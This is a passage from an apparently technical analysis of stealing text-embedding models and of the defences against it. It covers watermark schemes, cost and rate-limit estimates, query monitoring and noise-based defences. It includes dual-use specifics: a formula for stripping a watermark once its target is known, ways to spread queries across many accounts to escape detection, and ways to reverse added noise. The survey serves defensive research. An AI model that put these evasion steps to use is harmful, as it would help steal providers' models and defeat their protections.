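The threat model in *HaloMark* (Sharma, 2026) follows the principle. The attacker knows the full algorithm and holds many pairs of clean and watermarked vectors made with the same key, but lacks the key and can't submit vectors to the verifier to see whether they pass. HaloMark is meant to prove where a stored vector came from, not to catch copied models, so its results don't directly apply to model stealing. Its assumptions about what the attacker knows would still suit an embedding API well, except that a stealer would not normally have the clean vectors.

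Clean vectors would badly compromise EmbMarker because a stealer could use them to find the direction of its target vector. A marked vector is a mixture of the clean vector and the target, so the clean and marked vectors for one text define a plane that contains the target's direction. The planes for two different texts generally meet in a single line, which lies along that direction. A stealer could get the necessary pairs if the provider turned on the watermark after customers had already stored unmarked vectors from the same model.

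Changing a watermark's key also achieves less than changing a password. *WARDEN* (Shetty, Teng and colleagues, 2024) suggests that providers can update their watermarks regularly, which would protect the vectors they return from then on. But a copy trained before an update still carries the old watermark, and if the old key leaks, the thief can strip that watermark from everything the copy returns. The provider may leak the key itself when it checks a suspect service. Peng and colleagues' check sends the service texts made up entirely of secret words, which the service's operator could find in its logs. To convince a court, the provider might have to disclose the target vector too.

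### A test with the target vector given away

Shetty and colleagues tested EmbMarker against a stealer who has the target vector. They removed the component along that vector from every embedding the API had returned, trained a copy on the results, and ran the provider's watermark check on the copy.

To remove a direction from a vector, one subtracts the part of the vector that points that way and rescales what is left to length 1. If $\mathbf{e}$ is the returned vector and $\mathbf{w}$ is the target, both of length 1, then

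$$\mathbf{u} = \mathbf{e} - (\mathbf{e}\cdot\mathbf{w})\,\mathbf{w}, \qquad \mathbf{e}' = \frac{\mathbf{u}}{\lVert\mathbf{u}\rVert}$$

Suppose $\mathbf{e}$ = (0.48, 0.64, 0.6) and $\mathbf{w}$ = (0, 0, 1). Their cosine similarity is 0.6. Subtracting 0.6 times $\mathbf{w}$ from $\mathbf{e}$ leaves (0.48, 0.64, 0), which has length 0.8, and rescaling gives (0.6, 0.8, 0). The cosine similarity with $\mathbf{w}$ is now 0. The same steps reduce every other vector's similarity to 0, whether or not its text contained a secret word, so the copy can't learn a difference between the two cases. Removing one direction from a vector with 1,536 numbers does little damage, and Shetty and colleagues report a minimal effect on the vectors' usefulness.

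The provider's statistical test produces a p-value, the probability of a difference at least this large between texts with and without secret words if the suspect service carried no watermark. Peng and colleagues propose to allege copying when the p-value falls below 0.005. The table compares their results with those of the known-target test. MIND and AG News are collections of news articles, and Enron is a collection of emails.

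| Dataset | Watermark intact (Peng and colleagues) | No watermark (Peng and colleagues) | Target known and removed (Shetty and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST2 | below 0.00001 | above 0.34 | above 0.83 |
| MIND | below 0.00001 | above 0.08 | above 0.57 |
| AG News | below 0.000000001 | above 0.03 | above 0.57 |
| Enron | below 0.000001 | above 0.03 | above 0.17 |

Verification failed on all four datasets. It didn't fail worse on SST2 than on Enron, because p-values vary widely by chance when there is no effect. When Shetty and colleagues ran the check on SST2 with the watermark intact, texts with secret words were closer to the target by 3.56 percentage points of cosine similarity. With the target removed, the gap was 0.00 points on three datasets and 0.09 on AG News.

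The stealer in this test didn't need the secret words, but knowing only that part of EmbMarker's key should also be enough to defeat it. The stealer could discard every text that contains one of the words and so never train on a marked vector. If each of the 20 words occurs in at most 1% of texts, this would remove at most a fifth of the copy dataset. Peng and colleagues' experiments suggest that this would work. They also tested RedAlarm, an older scheme that marks only texts containing one particular rare word. The copies showed no detectable watermark on any of the four datasets, which Peng and colleagues attribute to the word hardly appearing in the stealer's texts.

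A watermark that fails once the stealer knows its target doesn't violate Kerckhoffs's principle, which allows a system to fail when its key leaks. The known-target test doesn't measure how hard the key is to get, which is what matters. Shetty and colleagues then estimated the target from the collected vectors alone. To the extent that such estimates succeed, the provider can't keep its key secret while selling its vectors.

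The damage from a leak also depends on the watermark's design. EmbMarker moves every marked vector towards the same target, so leaking that target defeats the whole scheme. Shetty and colleagues spread the watermark over several targets, so a stealer who learned one would still have to find the others.

Sharma built approximate versions of several other schemes and gave attackers their secret directions. The detection score for one, WET, fell to about 0.50, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. A version of ESpeW, which alters different entries depending on the vector, survived this attack, though it had scored only about 0.71 before it. Its score fell to about 0.55 against an attacker who had no key but had trained a network on 100,000 pairs of clean and watermarked vectors.

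## Which texts the stealer has and how many queries it can afford

A stealer needs texts to send to the API and money to pay for the vectors. Peng and colleagues assume it has both, and at late-2026 prices both are easy to get. OpenAI charges less than $100 to embed about nine million short texts with its most capable embedding model, and one account can collect the vectors in a few hours.

### The copy dataset

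Almost any large collection of unlabelled text can serve as a copy dataset, whether or not it resembles what the provider trained on. Tamber and colleagues used only MS MARCO, which contains 8.8 million passages from web pages and 809,000 search queries. They dropped passages that repeated the beginning or end of another passage, which left about 8.4 million. They used both passages and queries because a model may embed the two differently. With this data, their larger copies reached about 89% of the originals' average score on the BEIR search benchmarks.

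The results behind that average differ widely between subjects. The table gives the share of the original's score (nDCG@10) that the larger copies kept when they embedded both queries and passages.

| Test collection | Subject | Copy of Cohere's model | Copy of OpenAI's model |
|---|---|---|---|
| MS MARCO | General web text, the source of the copy dataset | 101% | 96% |
| Quora | Questions posted online | 95% | 99% |
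| NFCorpus | Nutrition and medicine | 95% | 93% |
| FiQA | Finance | 88% | 73% |
| BioASQ | Biomedical research | 76% | 69% |

The copies did best on the kind of text they had trained on and badly on biomedical research, perhaps because a copy learns little about subjects that its training texts rarely mention. But they also did well on NFCorpus, which is medical too, so subject matter can't be the whole explanation. The questions in some collections may be harder for a small network. Tamber and colleagues suggest trying larger and more varied copy datasets next, which would help to separate the two causes.

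This may not matter to a stealer with a narrow purpose. Someone who wants to search medical papers, for example, can make the copy dataset out of medical papers. Building a general rival service is harder, because the copy dataset has to cover everything the rival's customers might send. OpenAI advertises its larger model, *text-embedding-3-large*, for "both english and non-english tasks", but MS MARCO's texts are in English. They also average roughly 74 tokens, while the API accepts up to 8,192. Cohere's newer Embed 5 takes images as well as text, and up to 128,000 tokens at a time. To copy everything these models can handle, a stealer would need images, long documents and texts in many languages.

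The choice of texts may affect which training objective works best. The contrastive objective that did well on stolen image encoders did worse than plain cosine similarity for Tamber and colleagues. With 100,000 texts and Cohere's model as the target, its best average over six search tests was 47.1, against 52.1 for cosine similarity. They suggest that pushing vectors apart may hurt when many texts in the copy dataset are similar. However, they tried only two values of the objective's main setting, so better tuning might close the gap.

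Wang and Cheng, who proposed the GuardEmb watermark, assume that the stealer's texts differ significantly from the data used for both the model and its watermark. In their threat model, they call this mismatch "a critical vulnerability" for the defender to exploit, but in their introduction they present it as part of what makes the setting challenging. These descriptions can both be true, because unfamiliar texts weaken the stealer's copy but also make it harder for a trained verifier to recognise the watermark in the copy's vectors. In each experiment, they built the watermark from three text collections and had the stealer use a fourth.

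This is a sensible way to test detection, but it is risky to assume the same mismatch for real stealers. Anyone can download MS MARCO, and a company that sells search embeddings may well have trained on it. The stealer's texts also determine how often the provider's secret words appear, and so how much of the watermark the copy is trained on.

### Vectors that need no queries

A stealer can get some vectors without querying the API. Tamber and colleagues point out that Cohere has published its vectors for the MS MARCO passages and the BEIR collections on Hugging Face. Researchers use them to run search experiments without paying to embed millions of passages. A stealer can download the same files and train on them without opening a Cohere account or facing a rate limit.

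These vectors come from the English v3 model, which Tamber and colleagues copied. Cohere still recommended v3 as one of the replacements when it retired its v2 models in April 2026. A provider also can't take back files that people have already downloaded.

If a provider has published unmarked vectors from its model, a copy trained only on them will have no watermark. A stealer could also send the same texts to the live API to get the pairs of clean and marked vectors that expose EmbMarker's secret target. A provider that plans to watermark its service should therefore mark any vectors it publishes from the same model and treat those it published earlier as a risk.

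Customers can also share the vectors they receive. Wang and Cheng ran their experiments on OpenAI vectors that Peng and colleagues had already collected. That was ordinary scientific reuse, but a stealer could also obtain vectors from other customers, so the number of queries it sends is only a lower bound on the number of vectors it holds.

### What a copy costs

Providers charge by the token, so the price of the vectors depends on how much text the stealer sends:

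$$C = \frac{N \cdot L \cdot k \cdot p}{1{,}000{,}000}$$

$C$ is the cost in dollars, $N$ is the number of training texts, $L$ is their average length in tokens, and $p$ is the price per million tokens. The stealer sends $k$ versions of each text, where $k$ is 1 unless the stealer is trying to evade a watermark.

Tamber and colleagues estimated that they spent $88 on vectors from OpenAI, at $0.13 per million tokens, and $68 on vectors from Cohere, at $0.10 per million. Each figure implies about 680 million tokens. The estimates cover about 9.2 million texts, with 8.7 million used for training and 500,000 held back to choose the best version of each copy.

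Training the copy cost about as much as querying the API, or more. At an estimated rent of $0.74 an hour for a suitable graphics processor, a copy built on BERT-base took 104 hours and cost $77 to train, while one built on BERT-large took 268 hours and cost $198. The most expensive combination, a BERT-large copy of OpenAI's model, cost $286 including the queries.

A stealer can spend far less than this. The table shows the scores of the BERT-base copies of OpenAI's model and their approximate costs. These costs exclude the held-back texts, which add $4 or $5. The scores come from searches over MS MARCO, where OpenAI's own model scored 71.7.

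| Training texts | Cost of vectors | Cost of training | Copy's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | $1 | $4 | 59.4 |
| 400,000 | $4 | $15 | 64.9 |
| 8.7 million | $83 | $77 | 68.6 |

The first $5 buys a copy with 83% of the original's score. Another $14 or so adds 5.5 points, and a further $141 adds only 3.7. Small copy datasets work this well partly because the stealer pays for each vector once but can train on it repeatedly. Tamber and colleagues went through the two smaller datasets up to 200 times and the full one 50 times. The scores overstate how well the copies work in general, because the test passages came from the same collection as the training texts. Tamber and colleagues didn't report how the smaller copies of OpenAI's model did on other subjects, where a few hundred thousand texts might be far too few.

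As of November 2026, OpenAI still charges $0.13 per million tokens for the larger model, so the vectors in that study would still cost $88. OpenAI's *Pricing* lists the smaller model at $0.02, which would reduce the total to about $14. In a forum thread, *Pricing discrepancy for embedding models between Pricing page and Model docs*, an OpenAI employee gave the larger model's batch price as $0.065, half the normal rate, so a stealer who can wait could copy its vectors for $44. The price tracker CloudPrice lists Cohere's Embed 4 at $0.12, or about $81 for the same amount of text, though the exact figure depends on how each company's tokenizer splits it.

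Longer texts cost more to embed. A million documents of 2,000 tokens each would cost $260 with OpenAI's larger model, three times as much as Tamber and colleagues' whole dataset. Even so, a provider would struggle to price stealers out, because many honest customers also have millions of documents to embed, and a price high enough to deter a stealer would drive those customers away too.

### How long one account needs

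Rate limits cap how much an account can send per minute and depend on how much it has spent. According to OpenAI's *Create embeddings*, one request can carry up to 2,048 texts and 300,000 tokens in total, so 9.2 million short texts fit into about 4,500 requests. Every paid account can send at least 5,000 requests a minute to the larger model, so the number of tokens is the limit that matters. The table combines that limit with the spending thresholds in OpenAI's *Rate limits*.

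| Account tier | Total credit purchased to qualify | Tokens per minute | Time to embed 9.2 million texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Build | $5 | 1 million | 11.3 hours |
| Launch | $100 | 5 million | 2.3 hours |
| Grow | $500 | 10 million | 1.1 hours |

A stealer who buys $100 of credit moves to the Launch tier automatically and can pay for the whole job. The real times would be somewhat longer, because OpenAI also limits how quickly traffic may grow. Its rule of thumb is that an account sending a million tokens a minute should increase its traffic by no more than 50% every 15 minutes. Starting at that rate, a Launch account would need just under three hours and a Grow account just over two. A free account, at 40,000 tokens a minute, would need almost 12 days.

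Cohere's limits are tighter. *Different Types of API Keys and Rate Limits* sets a limit of 2,000 texts a minute for the embedding service, for both free trial and paid keys. At that rate, embedding 9.2 million texts takes 3.2 days. Trial keys are also limited to 1,000 calls a month, so the stealer would have to pay. Cohere's separate endpoint for bulk embedding jobs has its own limit and might be faster.

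None of this is much of an obstacle. OpenAI says it sets rate limits to prevent abuse such as flooding the service with requests, to share access fairly and to manage the load on its servers. Limits set for those purposes have to leave room for large customers, and a stealer needs no more room than they do. A Grow account at full speed could send more than 14 billion tokens in a day, about 21 times as many as Tamber and colleagues' copy dataset contains. OpenAI applies the limits to each organization, so a stealer who registered several could divide the work among them. A provider could impose stricter limits on accounts that look suspicious, but it would first have to tell them apart from ordinary customers.

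### Two assumptions about the stealer's means

Peng and colleagues assume a stealer with enough money to keep querying, but their experiments require very little money. The four text collections on which they trained copies contain between 33,716 and 130,383 texts. They give the average text lengths without a unit, but even if these are in words, embedding all four collections with OpenAI's larger model would cost less than $10. Tamber and colleagues' copy dataset is more than 60 times the size of the largest of the four. Peng and colleagues' experiments therefore test EmbMarker only against a stealer with a small copy dataset, although their threat model allows a larger one. A stealer with more texts would have more marked vectors, both to train the copy on and to search for signs of the watermark.

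Wang and Cheng also assume that the stealer has money for queries, but that it has less computing power than the provider, which would limit its ability to train large models or run exhaustive attacks. The assumption about computing power is almost certainly true, but a stealer with much less than OpenAI could still have far more than the single rented graphics processor that trained the larger of Tamber and colleagues' copies in about 11 days.

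Computing power would matter if the stealer went beyond these copies, either by starting from a much bigger language model or by training dozens of copies and keeping the one with the weakest watermark. Both multiply the computation needed for training. Describing the stealer's computing power as "less than the provider" doesn't settle whether it could do either, but stating a number of processor hours would.

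### Extra queries for evasion

Some ways of weakening a watermark need several vectors for each training text. For example, the stealer might send altered or paraphrased versions of the text and combine the returned vectors.

Suppose the stealer sends every text along with ten altered versions, so $k$ in the cost formula rises from 1 to 11. With OpenAI's larger model, the bill for 9.2 million texts rises from $88 to $968. Buying that much credit would move the stealer up to the Grow tier, and sending everything would take about 13 hours. Training the copy costs no more than before if the stealer first combines each text's eleven vectors into one. The alterations can also cost almost nothing, since a short script can delete or swap words.

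With Cohere, time is a bigger obstacle than money. Eleven vectors per text would cost about $750 at the 2024 price, but collecting them would take five weeks at the limit of 2,000 texts a minute. The stealer could spread the queries over several accounts or ask Cohere for a higher limit, though asking might attract attention.

Querying each text along with five paraphrases of it takes six queries per text and costs $528 at OpenAI. The stealer also has to produce the paraphrases. GPT-4.1 nano, one of the cheapest text-generating models on OpenAI's price list, costs $0.05 per million tokens read and $0.20 per million tokens written in batch jobs. At those prices, writing five paraphrases of every text in the copy dataset would cost roughly $710, more than all the vectors. A stealer could avoid this charge by running an open model on its own hardware, but that would take more processor time.

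These bills would matter to a student, but not to a company planning to sell a rival service. The stealer can also keep the budget fixed and use fewer texts. The $83 that buys one vector for each of 8.7 million training texts would also buy eleven vectors for each of about 790,000. Tamber and colleagues' results suggest that a BERT-base copy of OpenAI's model trained on that many texts should score between 64.9 and 68.6. Evasion would then lower the copy's search quality by at most 3.7 points, if the combined vectors are as good to learn from as the original ones. They are probably a little worse, since an altered text doesn't mean exactly what the original did.

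## Why every customer receives watermarked vectors

A provider that watermarks its embedding API also alters the vectors it sells to honest customers. Peng and colleagues justify this by saying that providers generally find it hard to detect malicious behaviour, so the service "has to be delivered to users, including adversaries, equally". They give no evidence that detection is hard, and even if it is, their conclusion needs a few more steps.

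### The argument for equal delivery

Written out in full, the argument has three premises:

1. A copy picks up a watermark only from marked vectors in its training data.
2. The provider can't reliably tell which customers are stealers.
3. The provider can't mark a vector after delivering it.

The provider must therefore mark every customer's vectors, since any customer could be a stealer. The first premise describes how Peng and colleagues' scheme works, and the second is the reason they give. The third is an inference, but a safe one, because stealers keep the vectors on their own computers.

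Watermarking only after a provider becomes suspicious could start too late, because collection is so fast. At full speed, an account on OpenAI's Launch tier can embed 300 million tokens in an hour, about 44% of what Tamber and colleagues used to copy OpenAI's larger model. If the provider switched on the watermark after that hour, nearly half of the copy's training data would be unwatermarked. The stealer could also resend some earlier texts and compare the old vectors with the new ones.

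Sending clean vectors to trusted customers is risky because a stealer who gains access to one trusted account can send the same texts through it and an ordinary account, then compare the results. If a text's two vectors clearly differ, the one from the ordinary account is watermarked. Doing this with 100,000 short texts would cost about $2 with OpenAI's larger embedding model. Peng and colleagues don't discuss this attack, but clean and watermarked vectors for the same texts are what a stealer needs to find EmbMarker's secret target.

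Customers also need consistent vectors, because they compare new queries with document vectors stored months earlier. Switching on a watermark that barely changes the vectors would do little damage to a stored index, but one that changes them completely would make the index useless. This too is an inference, and it only gives providers a reason not to change an account's treatment midway. They could still treat accounts differently from the start.

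The argument shows that every customer's vectors should be watermarked, but it leaves open whether they should all carry the same watermark.

### What honest customers lose

Peng and colleagues derive two requirements from the fact that every customer receives watermarked vectors. The watermark must not harm customers' own tasks, since nearly all customers are honest, and it must be hard for stealers to detect, since they receive it too. *Robust and Minimally Invasive Watermarking for EaaS* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) lists both among the properties an embedding watermark needs. Its scheme, ESpeW, replaces only a small share of each marked vector's entries.

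*Geometry-Aware Localized Watermarking for Copyright Protection in Embedding-as-a-Service* proposes a scheme called GeoMark and compares the harm done by four watermarks. The table gives the range of similarity across four text collections and the largest drop in accuracy on any of them.

| Scheme | Cosine similarity of marked vectors to the originals | Largest fall in classification accuracy |
|---|---|---|
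| WARDEN | 97.6% to 97.9% | 0.12 points |
| ESpeW | 96.9% to 97.1% | 0.19 points |
| GeoMark | 97.5% to 98.2% | 0.31 points |
| WET | −1.5% to 1.0% | 0.52 points |

WET applies one secret linear transformation to every vector, so its vectors are almost entirely unlike the originals. Accuracy barely changes because the classifier is trained only on the transformed vectors. New customers would hardly notice WET, but anyone with an existing index of unmarked vectors would have to rebuild it.

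The other three schemes would disrupt an existing index much less. A cosine similarity of 98% corresponds to a turn of about 11 degrees, which is less than the angle between the soup and dinner sentences in the toy example but can still change which of two similar documents ranks first. The schemes that pull marked vectors towards a shared target also make marked texts look more alike than their meanings justify. The GeoMark paper and Peng and colleagues measured accuracy on classification, which tolerates small changes better than search does because a text only has to stay on the right side of a boundary.

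Wang and colleagues also warn against judging harm by task accuracy alone, since the randomness of training can hide small effects. They report that ESpeW changes cosine similarity by less than 1%, whereas the GeoMark paper reports about 3% for the same scheme. It isn't clear why the figures differ, but a provider should measure the change on its own model before promising customers that a watermark is harmless.

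Long documents may be a bigger problem than any of these figures show. With EmbMarker, the more secret words a text contains, the closer its vector moves to the target, and at four words the provider returns the target itself. Short texts rarely contain four. But suppose that each of the 20 secret words occurs in 0.75% of short passages, the middle of Peng and colleagues' range, and that a long document is as varied as 35 unrelated passages. The chance that the document contains any given secret word is then 1 − 0.9925³⁵, or about 23%, so it contains between four and five of them on average. The customer would often get back a vector unrelated to the document.

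Real documents stick to their subject, so the average would probably be lower, but most of a law firm's files could happen to contain several secret words. Providers could avoid this by requiring more secret words in longer texts. Peng and colleagues' collections of reviews, emails and news don't test this problem.

The evidence that stealers can't detect the mark is also limited. In two-dimensional plots, marked and unmarked vectors overlapped. When a single secret word was enough to replace a vector entirely, the marked vectors became easy to spot and accuracy fell. The plots rule out a crude watermark, but reducing 1,536 dimensions to two can hide a difference that a suitable calculation would find.

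With suitable settings, watermarking every customer's vectors has little effect on customers who embed short texts. This is a better reason to watermark everyone's vectors than the difficulty of detecting attackers. A provider that blocks an honest customer loses that customer, but watermarking an honest customer's vectors usually does little harm. A detector would therefore have to be very good before it made sense to rely on it instead.

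### Watching for suspicious queries

Researchers have been trying for years to detect model theft as it happens. In *Do Defenses Against LLM Extraction Work Across Attacks?*, Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) sort defences for text-generating models by when they act: some inspect queries, some modify answers and some examine the finished copy. One of the three query detectors they include dates from 2018.

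That detector is PRADA, which Juuti, Szyller and colleagues (2018) built for image classifiers. For each new image, it measures the distance to the nearest earlier image from the same customer that the model put in the same class. An honest customer's distances roughly follow a bell curve. Attackers at the time generated many of their images by altering earlier ones by a fixed step, which produced spikes in the distribution of distances. Once PRADA has more than 100 distances, it tests whether they still fit a bell curve and raises an alarm if they don't.

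On a model that recognizes handwritten digits, PRADA detected two attacks within 140 queries and a third after 5,560, with no false alarms. That is early enough to answer the objection about timing. On a model that recognizes road signs, PRADA missed one attack unless the researchers tightened the detection threshold, and the tighter threshold caused many false alarms when they simulated a self-driving car photographing the same sign repeatedly.

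PRADA relies on stealers inventing their queries, but people who steal text embeddings can send ordinary text. *D-ADD* (2025) makes the same point about images, calling PRADA unsuitable against KnockoffNets, an attack that queries a model with pictures from other collections. Juuti and colleagues estimate that even a stealer who invents queries could restore the bell curve PRADA checks for by adding three to ten dummy queries for each useful one, though suitable dummy images were difficult to find in practice. They also concede that a stealer could spread the queries over several accounts.

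A stealer collecting embeddings in bulk can look exactly like an honest customer indexing documents. Tamber and colleagues built their dataset for copying models from MS MARCO, which researchers routinely embed to test search systems. If a researcher and a stealer send the same passages in the same order, the provider can't tell them apart by analyzing the passages. It would need other evidence, such as who is paying.

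Khilar (2026), in *The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction*, puts a number on this problem. Suppose honest groups that behave just like a stealing campaign turn up in a fraction $\pi$ of weeks, independently of other traffic. If the provider tolerates false alarms in at most a fraction $\alpha$ of weeks, then

$$\text{chance of catching the campaign} \le \frac{\alpha}{\pi}$$

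With $\alpha$ = 1% and $\pi$ = 10%, the provider catches at most 10% of such campaigns, whatever test it uses. This limit is severe only if such honest groups are fairly common, and nobody has published how common they are for embedding APIs.

Detecting stealers from their queries also has a theoretical limit, which doesn't depend on honest customers resembling them. In *Theoretical Limits of Provable Security Against Model Extraction by Efficient Observational Defenses* (2023), Ari Karchmer considers defences that analyse the distribution of a customer's queries. He calls a defence complete if honest customers can use the model freely, and sound if it catches stealers before they reverse-engineer the model. He proves that when a reasonably small decision tree can compute the model, no efficient defence that meets even a basic form of completeness can be sound.

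The proof assumes that learning a hidden rule from noisy examples, a standard problem in cryptography, is as hard as most cryptographers believe. It uses covert learning, which Canetti and Karchmer introduced in 2021. *Covert Quantum Learning* (Anand, Caro and colleagues, 2025) describes the aim of covert learning as keeping private both how the learner collects data and what it concludes.

The theorem means that a provider can't promise that studying queries alone will catch every attacker who tries to steal any model, and a company that advertises this kind of detection should say which attackers it is meant to catch. The theorem doesn't prove that attackers stealing embeddings can always avoid detection, because an embedding model is very different from a small decision tree. It also doesn't cover checks on identity or payment.

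### Collection through many accounts

Large AI companies detected some distillation in 2026. According to Khilar, Anthropic reported one operation that used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts and others that relayed real users' requests. Google reported a campaign of more than 100,000 prompts. The NSA and other US agencies described industrial-scale campaigns that switched automatically to other routes of access. Providers can therefore sometimes find stealers, which counts against the strongest reading of Peng and colleagues' premise, but these reports don't show what share the companies missed.

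The campaigns in these reports targeted models that write text. Someone copying an embedding model has less need for many accounts, since one paid account can collect enough vectors in hours. But using many accounts would make the copying very hard to detect. If 24,000 accounts split the 9.2 million texts that Tamber and colleagues embedded, each would embed about 383. An account could send that many in one request, for less than half a cent at OpenAI's price for the larger model.

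Khilar tested whether a provider could find such a group from its queries alone, when payment and network records don't link the accounts. He planted 50 stealing accounts among real users of a chatbot, each sending no more queries than a typical user. Every week, his monitor summarised what each account asked about, compared this with recent traffic and looked for accounts whose queries shifted together. It raised an alarm if the most coordinated group stood out more than those in earlier weeks without stealing accounts.

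On 17 weeks of data not used in its design, the monitor caught obvious campaigns, those built from narrow question sets, in 86% to 100% of weeks, with about 2% false alarms. A version based on whether accounts moved together caught campaigns padded with natural prompts in 50% to 96% of weeks. Monitors that examined one account at a time caught almost nothing in the earlier weeks used for development.

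Copying an embedding model probably looks more like the campaigns Khilar couldn't catch, because someone who wants a general model has good reason to send broad, ordinary text. The campaigns that were easy to catch consisted of mathematics or programming questions. During development, the main detector caught a broad set of instructions in only 1% of weeks, and did no better with random prompts from real users.

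In Khilar's tests, campaigns that escaped every detector gave the copy at most 42% of the gain in mathematical ability that a detectable campaign did. Attackers may lose much less by hiding when they copy an embedding model, because ordinary web passages were enough for Tamber and colleagues to make their copies.

A stealer's accounts are also harder to detect when they are a small share of the total. Khilar's 50 accounts made up 14% to 50% of those his monitor examined, and when their share was 2.5% or less, he found no detector that worked reliably. Honest users who ran a standard mathematics test from several accounts also set off the alarm in about 80% of weeks. Such an alarm could give staff a reason to investigate, but a provider shouldn't cut off customers because of it.

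### Degrading the vectors of customers who explore widely

Dubiński, Pawlak and colleagues (2023), in *Bucks for Buckets (B4B)*, object that a watermark acts only after the theft. B4B instead gradually degrades the vectors of any account whose queries cover too much of the vector space, so the provider doesn't have to decide who is stealing. An honest customer with one task, such as sorting pictures of clothes, uses a small part of the space, while someone copying the whole model needs vectors from all of it.

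To measure exploration, B4B sorts vectors into 4,096 buckets, so that similar vectors tend to share one, and counts how many buckets an account has filled. It then adds random noise to each vector, with a standard deviation of

$$\sigma = \lambda\left(e^{\ln(\alpha/\lambda)\,c/\beta} - 1\right)$$

Here $c$ is the fraction of buckets filled, $\alpha$ is the noise the provider wants to add when $c$ reaches $\beta$, and $\lambda$ keeps the noise tiny until then. Dubiński and colleagues used $\alpha$ = 1, $\beta$ = 0.8 and $\lambda$ = 0.000001. With these values, an account that has filled 30% of the buckets gets noise of about 0.0002, and one that has filled 80% gets noise of 1. In their tests, noise of about 0.5 was enough to reduce a classifier to guessing.

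B4B also transforms each account's vectors differently, for example by shuffling their entries, to stop stealers from splitting the work across accounts. The table shows how accurately classifiers built on the resulting vectors or copies label CIFAR10's small photographs.

| Customer | Without B4B | With B4B |
|---|---|---|
| Honest, embedding only CIFAR10 | 90.4% | 90.2% |
| Stealer, one account, 50,000 images | 65.2% | 35.7% |
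| Stealer, one account, 100,000 images | 68.1% | 12.0% |
| Stealer, two accounts, 50,000 images each | not reported | 39.6% |
| Stealer, six accounts, about 16,700 images each | not reported | 26.6% |

Sending more queries from one account made the copy worse, and using two accounts helped only a little. Dubiński and colleagues also suggest penalties other than noise, such as higher prices or slower answers. A higher price would harm an honest customer with broad needs less than noise would, because the customer could still buy good vectors.

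B4B probably would not work as well for text, because an honest customer such as a web search company, a news archive or a general chatbot may fill as much of the embedding space as a stealer does. Juuti and colleagues raised this objection in 2018 to an earlier defence that tracked exploration. Also, a stealer who wants only a medical model could stay in one part of the space and receive good vectors.

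The figures for several accounts also depend on a fixed total of 100,000 queries. To combine the accounts' vectors, the simulated stealer sent the same 10,000 images through each account and learned how the transformations related to one another. Dubiński and colleagues point out that with ten accounts, this would use all the queries and leave none for copying. A stealer with more money could send more queries.

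Combining accounts might be cheap for someone stealing text embeddings. Customers need the transformation to preserve cosine similarities, which rules out most changes other than shuffling or rotating the vector. Without noise, a stealer could work out the linear relation between two accounts' vectors by embedding the same texts through both. This would take about as many texts as the vector has entries, provided the texts' vectors were varied enough. For OpenAI's larger model, that's about 3,072 texts, which would add about three cents per account, or $710 for 24,000 accounts. Turning vectors into zeros and ones was the hardest transformation to undo in Dubiński and colleagues' tests, but it lowered honest users' accuracy on CIFAR10 by 1.6 points.

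Account-specific transformations would also cause trouble for honest customers. Two companies that merged could not search each other's indexes, and the vectors Cohere published for researchers would be useless to anyone querying its API.

### Undoing the noise

A stealer can also try to clean up degraded vectors. The simplest way is to send the same text repeatedly and average the vectors returned. For yes-or-no classifiers, *Exploring Connections Between Active Learning and Model Extraction* (2018) proves that repeating queries can overcome randomised answers with only a logarithmic increase in the number of queries.

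Averaging vectors costs more, since reducing the noise tenfold takes 100 answers per text. One pass through Tamber and colleagues' texts costs $88, so 100 would cost $8,800, which a company might still pay. Repeating a text wouldn't fill any new buckets, so B4B wouldn't increase the penalty. The provider could always add the same noise to the same text, which would also give customers the consistency they need. The stealer would then have to reword each text slightly.

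*BESA* (Ren, Liang and colleagues, 2025) describes a more general cleaning method for image encoders. The attacker trains 128 encoders and applies known defences to them to produce pairs of clean and degraded vectors. They then train one set of networks to identify which defence a provider uses and another to turn degraded vectors back into clean ones. Finally, the attacker cleans each vector from the real service before training the copy on it.

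BESA was tested against rounding, added noise and a defence that keeps only the largest entries of each vector. It helped most on handwritten digits when the provider combined rounding and noise, raising the accuracy of one attack's copy from 71.2% to 95.9%. On CIFAR10 with noise alone, it raised the accuracy of another attack's copy from 62.3% to 78.6%. BESA also helped against defences missing from its training, though usually by less. In one such case, accuracy rose from 57.4% to 64.5%.

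Ren and colleagues discuss B4B but don't test BESA against it. BESA might do worse there, because B4B's noise changes as an account explores more of the embedding space, and each account has its own transformation. Still, the BESA results suggest that testing noise only against a stealer who trains on the vectors as they arrive is not enough. Degrading vectors can make copying harder, but it can't replace a watermark unless it also works against stealers who try to reverse the degradation.

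### Rate limits, identity checks and personal marks

Stricter rate limits would give the provider time to investigate, but they would also delay honest customers, and a stealer could get around them by using many accounts. To make embedding 9.2 million texts take a year, OpenAI would have to limit each account to about 25,000 texts a day. An honest customer with a million documents would then wait 40 days for an index, while a stealer with 100 accounts would embed all 9.2 million texts in less than four.

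Identity checks, such as requiring a verified company or payment card, would make 100 accounts much harder to get. Khilar notes that providers already link accounts through payment, network and device records, but that a determined attacker can scrub these signals. The checks would still help find the rest of a group. In his tests, a provider who already knew 30% of the stealing accounts could find 96% to 100% of them by looking for others that moved with them. The tests assumed that the provider knew the size of the campaign and could choose the ideal alarm threshold, so real results would probably be worse.

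A provider could also give each customer a different watermark. Everyone would still receive marked vectors, and the provider could trace a suspect service's vectors to the account they came from. This could help the provider enforce its contract, since it would know who had accepted the terms. None of the schemes compared above does this, so its strengths and weaknesses can only be inferred.

One weakness of giving each customer a different watermark is that two accounts could compare their vectors. If the secret words differed, a text might come back marked for one account and clean for the other. If the words were the same but the targets differed, neither account would get a clean vector for a marked text, but the comparison would still reveal which texts were marked.

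If each customer had a different mark, the provider would have to test a suspect service for every one. With 10,000 customers and Peng and colleagues' threshold of 0.005, about 50 marks would appear to match by chance. To keep the overall risk of a false match at 0.005, the provider would need a p-value below 0.0000005 for each mark. Of the four text collections in Peng and colleagues' main comparison, only AG News has a p-value that is certain to pass. Using more test texts could lower the other p-values, but a stealer who used many accounts would dilute each mark.

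Peng and colleagues themselves suggest treating customers differently. They found that the best secret words depend on the texts a stealer sends, because a word that never appears in those texts adds no watermark. They propose, as future work, preparing several sets of words and choosing one according to "the statistics of the stealer's previously requested data". Taken literally, this requires the provider to identify the stealer, which they had said was difficult.

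The provider could avoid the contradiction by choosing each customer's secret words from that customer's past queries. But it would need to mark the first vectors before it had seen enough queries to choose, and customers who sent different texts could get different secret words. A stealer with two accounts could cause this deliberately by sending medical papers through one and film reviews through the other, then compare the vectors each account received for the same sentence.

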